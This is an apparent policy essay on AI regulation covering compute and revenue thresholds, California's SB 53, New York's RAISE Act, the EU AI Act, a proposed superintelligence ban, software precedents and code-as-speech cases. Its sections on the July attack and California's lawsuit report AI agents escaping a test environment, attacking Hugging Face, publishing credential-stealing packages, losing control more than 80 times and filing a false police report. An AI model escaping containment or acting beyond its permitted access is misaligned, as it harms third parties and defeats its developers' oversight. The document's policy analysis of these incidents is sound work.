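In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) find serious faults in both use-based and model-based regulation.

They argue that rules on use, which supporters present as the light option, can be the heaviest because so many people use AI. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to services and opportunities such as jobs, loans or health care. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since the site uses an algorithm to select who sees it.

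Model-based rules burden fewer people, but they require defining what counts as a model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software, and it isn't obvious when the result is a new model that needs a new safety report. Some risks have little to do with any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a company that fails to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or that doesn't screen its employees for saboteurs. Hundreds of small models working together could also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the legal threshold.

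Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore prefer entity-based regulation, in which a company's characteristics determine whether the rules apply to it. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. A drug company is unlikely to make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. A bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so US regulators supervise the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI companies are more like banks, because these companies keep changing and running their systems after release.

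Under this approach a company could regularly report any dangerous capabilities it had found in its systems, and no official would have to decide which of them were new. The paper doesn't say how strict the rules should be. They could require only disclosure or be as demanding as the rules for nuclear power stations. Lawfare describes one design that the US executive branch was considering in 2026, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers.

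A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. That would be fairly easy to counter, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. It would be harder to deal with a future in which small companies could build very dangerous models cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that rules on the largest developers would still be necessary then but not enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for what else would be needed.

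Ng's position is closer to theirs than his motor analogy suggests. He wants stricter rules for AI companies with more users, and compares this to workplace safety law, which is stricter for large employers. The number of users is a property of a company or its product, not of the mathematics. But a threshold based on users would not cover a powerful model that a company runs only internally, as OpenAI did with its research model in July.

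### Whether a law can define AI

*Regulating "AI" Is Confusing* also argues that AI is too vague a category to regulate. US federal law defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. The essay points out that this definition covers the autocorrect in a twenty-year-old copy of Microsoft Word, because autocorrect makes recommendations. Ellul also worries that developers will design systems to fall just outside any definition.

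A broad definition of AI does little harm by itself, because the law's effect depends on which systems it places duties on. If a law defines AI so broadly that it includes autocorrect, but requires safety plans only for a much narrower group of models, Microsoft Word would not need a safety plan. The narrower group is difficult to define. The table compares three ways to define it in a law meant to prevent severe harm.

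| Definition based on | A case it could wrongly include | A case it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model that does well on biology exams but gives little practical help with a weapon | A model whose dangerous ability nobody finds until after its release |
| Training compute | Meta's Llama 3.1, under the EU's threshold | OpenAI's o1-mini, under a threshold of 10^26 operations |
| Revenue | A supermarket chain that trains a small model to predict sales | A well-funded AI laboratory with nothing to sell |

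Defining regulated models by their capabilities comes closest to what lawmakers care about, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

Training compute is much easier to measure. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from a Georgetown University research centre, adds that it has tracked capability closely for a given type of model, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. A company can also estimate it before training starts. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is

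C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the 10^25 at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities". *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing* saw no reason to think that the model posed any risk of catastrophe.

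A compute threshold can also miss a capable model. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it was almost certainly too small for the bill to cover. Much of its ability came from using computing power after training to work through a problem at length before answering. Caputo (2025) similarly argues that rules based on training compute will weaken as developers rely less on the first, largest stage of training.

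Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, explain that such errors occur because training compute is a stand-in for capability, which is a stand-in for risk. They also show how changing a bill's wording can replace one error with the other. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered a model if it passed 10^26 operations or could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so it included small but capable models. The final version covered a model only if it passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, which would have excluded large models once computing became cheap.

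Revenue is the easiest of the three to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities, but it doesn't measure danger. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars within a year without selling a product. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company if it spent enough. Legislators can also combine tests. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers that have passed 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in a year. This excludes the supermarket, but also any laboratory with no sales.

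### The superintelligence bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, shows how hard it can be to write a capability definition. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It has little chance of passing in the current Republican-controlled Congress.

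The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that could disempower humanity. But the bill as introduced covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The difference between matching and exceeding could decide whether a current model is legal. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that can equal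 human reasoning.

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Such characteristics include a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In the magazine Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen objected that this part of the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In their own press release, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, another listed trait.

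Schlangen also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. He says people could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualification.

This is a strong objection to the bill's wording. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs. Yet the criterion of a capacity to deceive humans, read literally, might cover any chatbot that can write a convincing lie. The sponsors could answer that they mean to cover some existing models because they think those models are already dangerous, and that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That position would be consistent, but it would make the bill much broader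 than a ban on future superintelligence.

Some people who want AI regulation also think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called for a federal AI agency in 2023 Senate testimony, could accept a temporary pause but opposes a permanent ban imposed by the United States alone. Marcus (2026) wrote *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in response to the announcement, before the sponsors introduced the full bill.

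Schlangen's objection doesn't show that nobody can define dangerous AI. Congress could delete the broadest traits, or replace "could lead to" with a list of tests that a model has to fail. Those tests would still misclassify some models, and how much the errors matter depends on what the law does to the people it covers. A company wrongly covered by a reporting rule has to write an unnecessary report. Under the Sanders bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless as well as intentional violations, so its definitions need to be far more precise.

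## How law already governs software and frontier AI

Governments have regulated some kinds of software for decades, so the claim that code cannot be regulated can be checked against that record. A witness who opposed a general AI law told Canada's parliament that nobody had regulated mathematics, statistics, databases or general software, and added, "I don't think the software industry did badly without general regulation" (testimony on openparliament.ca). The witness's description fits most software, since people can write and sell a game or a spreadsheet without permission, but governments do regulate software that flies aircraft, diagnoses patients or trades shares.

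### Aircraft software

A company cannot sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design, including the software. Manufacturers usually show that their software meets the FAA's requirements by following DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. They may propose another method, but they must persuade the FAA that it is as good.

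DO-178C sorts software by what would happen if it failed, from Level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and Level D software 26. Engineers write down what the software must do, link each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test the code against the requirements. FAA staff check some of this evidence themselves but leave much of it to the manufacturer's employees whom the FAA has authorised to act on its behalf.

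Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system and still crashed twice. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died. The code met its requirements, so testing it against them could not have revealed the danger. Boeing's mistakes were the requirements themselves and its assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The company later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked.

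The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compared two sensors, acted only once each time it was triggered, and could never overpower the pilots. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of company employees who carry out checks on the agency's behalf. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, most of it as compensation to airlines.

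Officials grounded every Boeing 737 MAX and required Boeing to change the plane's MCAS software, which is evidence against the claim that law can't control software. But they acted only after two crashes. The FAA had depended on Boeing for information about MCAS, and a regulator of frontier AI would similarly depend on developers for information about their systems.

### Medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show the FDA that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. A new kind of device needs more evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics, where it correctly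 identified about 87% of those who had more than mild disease and about 90% of those who did not. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI.

When a system keeps learning, the version in the clinic may no longer be the one the FDA reviewed. Congress addressed this in 2022 by letting companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan lists the changes a company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result the new version has to achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new review, but any other significant change needs one. For example, a company might retrain its software on images from a new camera, as long as accuracy on a fixed set of test images stays above an agreed level. This partly answers the complaint that AI changes too fast for regulators to keep up.

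The FDA's oversight has gaps, however. Most devices qualify by comparison with an older one, so many reach hospitals without a trial on patients. The FDA's authority also depends on the maker's intended use, so a chatbot whose developer does not offer it for diagnosis generally falls outside the rules for devices, even though people often ask general chatbots about their symptoms.

### Automated trading

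Knight Capital, the broker that lost more than $460 million to faulty software in August 2012, was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such accidents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in 2010 for brokers that connect directly to an exchange. These brokers must have controls that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that look like mistakes, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply. Brokers test their own controls and examiners can inspect them, but officials do not approve the trading software in advance.

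According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight had to install new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still contained a function nobody had used since 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched it on. In 2005, Knight had disconnected the part that stopped the function once it had bought or sold enough, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them.

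The case was the SEC's first under the rule. Besides paying the $12 million fine, Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC later fined Goldman Sachs $7 million and Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for similar failures. The rule did not stop all such failures, and nobody knows how many it has prevented. For AI, the rule's design is more interesting than its record, because it limits what a program can do to other people without requiring anyone to understand how the program reaches its decisions.

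### Europe's rules for software in general

The European Union goes further and regulates general software. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly any product containing software that can connect to another device or a network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers must assess security risks, fix known weaknesses before sale, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Most check their own products, but makers of some sensitive products, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor.

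Under the act's timetable, the duty to report began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give details within 72 hours. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It is far too early to say whether products have become more secure.

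The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, counted software as a product, but the new one expressly includes software and AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. The company also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from its own updates, or from what a system learns while under the company's control.

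The directive provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It would not compensate someone who only lost money by following an AI system's bad investment advice, or a company whose servers an AI agent broke into. No court has yet decided a case under it.

### Whether sector rules suit general models

Some critics of AI regulation accept most of this record but draw a different lesson from it. Steven Sinofsky, who led products at Microsoft for decades, summed up his view in the title *Software As Part of Everything Is Regulated…As Part of Everything* (Sinofsky, 2023). According to a conversation summary in *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he also thinks that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it, and that existing laws may already deal with many of the risks.

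The computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas sets out the argument more fully in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*. He points out that US nuclear, aviation, medical and telecommunications regulators each oversee the software in their own field and deal with the specific problems that arise there. He thinks a single "FDA for algorithms" would be completely impractical. Like Ng, he opposes rules aimed at a technology as such, and he notes that the law forbids killing people with knives but not making knives. He also argues that the novelty of AI is no reason to regulate it more heavily, because errors in ordinary software have done far more damage than AI has.

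Neither of them thinks software is beyond the law. But if rules work best when they address the problems of one field, as Arkoudas argues, the precedents from aviation and medicine may not carry over to general models, which have no single use. DO-178C would be especially hard to adapt because nobody can list everything a general model should do, as engineers can for a flight-control program, or link each requirement to particular weights. The FDA could check IDx-DR by looking at patients' eyes, but there is no single test like that for a model that writes both legal letters and computer code.

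The market access rule transfers better, because a limit on what a system may do can apply whatever the system is for. For instance, a rule could require an AI developer to cut its test models off from the internet and prove that the barrier holds. The Cyber Resilience Act is also a horizontal rule of the kind that Arkoudas opposes. The EU made it horizontal because the same security flaw can appear in a toy or a factory.

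The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows the limits of relying on sector rules. No sector regulator was in charge, because Hugging Face is not an airline or a hospital and most of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased model. Computer crime is illegal in every sector, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the research institute LawAI, finds only an arguable case for applying the main US computer-crime statute to such incidents. Courts would have to settle hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility, because no person at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face.

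In mid-2026, the US government learned of an urgent cybersecurity risk involving Anthropic's model Fable 5 and restricted the model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told The Next Web (2026) that the government was right to act but "found it had only one regulatory tool: an export control." The model came back online in July. Lawyers doubted that the measure would have survived a court challenge, since export controls were not designed for models that customers use over the internet. The episode shows that officials could restrict a leading model but had to improvise to do it.

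### The frontier AI laws

Legislators have responded with laws for the developers of the most capable models. The table compares the duties that three of these laws place on the largest developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Threshold for the strictest duties | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | The same | A presumption that applies above 10^25 operations |
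| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

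AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the California law, which defines a model weight as a "numerical parameter" that developers adjust through training. The drafters therefore knew that they were regulating companies that work with numbers. The law requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them, and how they protect unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

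When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

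SB 53 lets a company choose its own tests and safeguards, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own framework. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties. A company could respond by promising less, and the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether its promises are adequate. The law also doesn't make developers liable for harm that their models cause, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law as narrower than the vetoed SB 1047.

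The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that the strictest duties could cover. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would face the same $1 million per violation in California but up to $300 million in the EU.

New York copied most of California's definitions into the final version of the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in March 2026. The Act also requires large developers to tell a new state office who owns them, and it lets that office add further reporting rules (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office is still very small and had just made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It opened registration for developers on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's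 AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside check that California's law lacks. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits could reveal that a company isn't following its own framework, but an auditor who measures the company against that framework may not object if the framework is weak.

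These laws have some support among people who are wary of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

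The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes above its compute threshold, the provider must also notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused to when it came out in 2025.

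### Reporting the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of the duty to report incidents, and California's version, SB 53, worked badly. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured, and the agents injured nobody. A third kind requires harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI concludes that the law will often miss cases in which an agent escapes from a test and attacks another company. It also points out that SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that public data do not show whether OpenAI's internal model was that large.

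OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, but it is not clear that EU law required the report. The AI Act's drafters defined a serious incident before they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission has said that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but its guidance doesn't bind the courts. The act also may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. LawAI thinks the most likely trigger for a duty to report was the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public on 9 July.

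In an earlier incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident, and it has not said whether it reported the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. One report about the most famous incident is therefore weak evidence that the EU's system works.

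Legislators can fix most of these problems by changing the definitions. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend amendments that would cover loss of control. LawAI proposes requiring frontier developers to report events such as an autonomous cyberattack even if no one is hurt, and applying this requirement to all of their general models. Such amendments would close the gap that the July attack revealed, though later incidents may reveal others.

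### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes AI models as "complex software", which is the first premise of the code argument, and argues that OpenAI has to develop them safely "like any business".

The two laws named on its first page are much older than modern AI. One is the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is a public nuisance provision in the Civil Code of 1872. In broad terms, Bonta has to show that OpenAI misled people or treated them unfairly, or that its conduct was a substantial and unreasonable threat to the public.

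Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that they had escaped. He says the company was meanwhile assuring the public that it kept the tests under strict control. He also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

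The court has not ruled on these allegations. Public nuisance claims are also unpredictable. Californian cities and counties used one to obtain $305 million from former makers of lead paint in 2019, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a similar claim against the drug company Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

The case also shows how much enforcement depends on information. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. If that is true, the state had to sue without knowing the full extent of what OpenAI had done.

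In a separate suit, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups have used the same unfair competition law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites further incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout thinks ordinary law of this kind should be the foundation of AI policy. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that AI companies want special rules to escape the general ones. She says the threat of lawsuits made cars safer, and that investors avoid products that could bring heavy liability. Like Sinofsky, she stresses existing law, but she wants to strengthen it and then add safety laws. Her argument about investors will be easier to judge once a court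 has made an AI developer pay for an attack like the one in July.

### Whether the laws are obeyed and reduce harm

These laws, and the penalties companies have paid, are enough to refute the claim that software can't be regulated at all. They don't show that the new AI laws are worthwhile, because companies might not obey a law, and obeying it might not reduce harm.

There is little evidence yet about how well developers obey these laws. Leading companies publish safety frameworks, but this doesn't show that the law has changed their behaviour, because California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already doing so voluntarily. The attorney general does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53, and New York's law has not taken effect. Outsiders can't easily check compliance, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's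 first anonymised summary is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. A developer can also comply while telling the state very little. LawAI points out that under SB 53 companies must summarise only the internal risk assessments they choose to make, so a company can reduce what it has to report by doing less assessment.

Evidence about harm takes even longer to collect. The best evidence comes from aviation. According to MIT researchers, about one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. The recent figure includes both 737 MAX crashes. Better engines, weather forecasts and pilot training all contributed to the improvement, so nobody can say how much of it came from rules on software.

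There is no such evidence for frontier AI. The oldest of the state laws has been in force for less than a year, and a year without a catastrophe proves little when nobody expects one every year. Smaller failures would provide more data. OpenAI's 80 or so losses of control are the kind of event a regulator could count across all developers. A fall in the number from year to year would be some sign that safety was improving, provided that the companies were still looking for such incidents and the law required them to report what they found.

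## Whether code is protected speech

Even where governments are able to regulate software, judges may forbid them to. In the United States, this version of the code argument holds that AI models are code and code is speech, so governments may not restrict AI models. It rests on the First Amendment, which stops federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech. The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won’t Respect Freedom of Speech* makes the argument bluntly, in response to the government's restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026. Washington Examiner's *Why Regulating AI Will be Difficult*, from early 2024, is milder, calling AI "merely code and, thus, a form of speech" with "certain" constitutional protections. The word "certain" matters because governments may restrict many kinds of speech if they have a good enough reason.

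The argument concerns only American law. Europeans also have a right to free expression, but the European Convention on Human Rights lets governments limit it when necessary for aims such as public safety. An American company that offers its models in the EU must follow the EU's AI Act there, whatever American judges decide.

### How courts test a law that affects speech

American judges ask whether the First Amendment covers an activity and, if it does, whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. The slogan "code is speech" addresses only the first question. Picketing is speech too, but the Supreme Court has let a town ban pickets aimed at one person's home.

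How good the government's reason has to be depends on the level of scrutiny, meaning how strictly judges examine the law.

| Level of scrutiny | When judges usually apply it | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law does not restrict speech | The law has a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate | The law restricts speech only as a side effect of regulating something else | The aim is important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law does not restrict much more speech than it needs to |
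| Strict | The law singles out speech for its content | The aim is compelling, and no less restrictive law would achieve it |

Governments nearly always win under rational basis and usually lose under strict scrutiny, so much of the argument in court is about which level applies. That often depends on whether a law targets a message or what something does. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of David O'Brien, who had burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. Burning the card sent a message, but the law against destroying draft cards existed to keep conscription working, and it would also have applied to someone who burned a card to light a cigarette. A law against burning draft cards in protest would have targeted the message, and the government would probably have lost.

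John Coleman of the free speech group FIRE told Kentucky legislators that this established doctrine also applies to rules on AI (Coleman 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*). Many supporters of AI safety policy would agree, but they disagree with FIRE's allies about how it applies to each part of an AI system.

### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s the US government controlled exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it. The State Department refused permission for the academic paper describing his method and for the source code, which is the program written in a language people can read. A computer can't run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine follows.

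Bernstein sued, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely and to check each other's work. They took no position on object code. The dissenting judge considered encryption source code a tool mainly for encrypting messages, even if academics also used it to show colleagues what they had built.

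This ruling has no legal force, although people often cite it as settled law, as the Garrison Center does. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs online to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. But because code also makes computers do things, they said restrictions on it should face only intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

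*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) matters most for AI, because the Second Circuit accepted that code was speech and upheld a restriction on it anyway. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 federal law against distributing such tools. The court agreed that programmers can learn from both source code and object code. But Congress had restricted the program because it unlocked films, not because of anything it taught programmers. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order that forbade Corley to post the program.

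They also distinguished code by who or what receives it. Code that one programmer sends to another can be speech, but instructions that a programmer gives to a computer never are. A program's messages to its users may or may not be speech. In an earlier case, the same court had refused to protect software that gave customers signals to buy and sell futures, because the sellers expected customers to follow the signals mechanically.

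### Gun files and functional code

A recent appeals ruling is less favourable to the slogan. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

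The Third Circuit rejected that claim in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Anyone who claims its protection has to show that the restricted use of code expresses or communicates ideas. Under the ruling, judges should consider whether the code is source or object code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates.

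The judges also rejected the comparison with music, because a written score can't carry out a task on its own. They quoted the legal scholar Orin Kerr's remark that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone to rob a bank. The First Amendment doesn't protect a robbery just because it is instructive.

Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit because it had not explained what its files contained or how people used them, and had turned down a chance to add those details. The court did not decide that gun files are purely functional. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances, since it confirms that some code qualifies as protected speech.

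In August 2026 the company petitioned the Supreme Court to take the case and decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more" or only when there are further signs that the code is expressive (Defense Distributed, 2026). The next month the Court told New Jersey's attorney general to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026). If the justices take the case, their decision could replace all of these appeals rulings.

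### Printed algorithms and viruses

An AI system involves source code, weights, training and the model's outputs. The cases on source code don't settle whether the other three are protected speech.

Source code has the strongest claim to protection, especially on paper. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a cryptography textbook containing encryption source code, but refused to let him export a disk with the same code on it. The only difference was how easily a computer could use the code. A printed algorithm for training an AI model would have at least as strong a claim to protection as the textbook, and a law that banned it because of the ideas it taught would almost certainly face strict scrutiny.

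A computer virus is a harder case because the same code can be speech in one setting and a means of sabotage in another. A lecturer who shows students a few lines of a virus to explain how it spreads is communicating with them, but someone who sends those lines to a hospital's computers is not. The Third Circuit cited laws against distributing viruses and ransomware as examples of laws that the First Amendment does not automatically forbid.

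### A file of numbers that nobody can read

Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because they are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't understand by reading. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the encryption cases do not extend to weights. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but they use weights mainly to make a computer run a model.

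Researchers do learn from weights by analysing them with other software, and they share weights for that purpose. Rozenshtein answers this sort of objection with another of Kerr's examples. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to give someone the lock to take apart, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If an object counted as speech whenever people could learn about it by examining it, everything would be speech.

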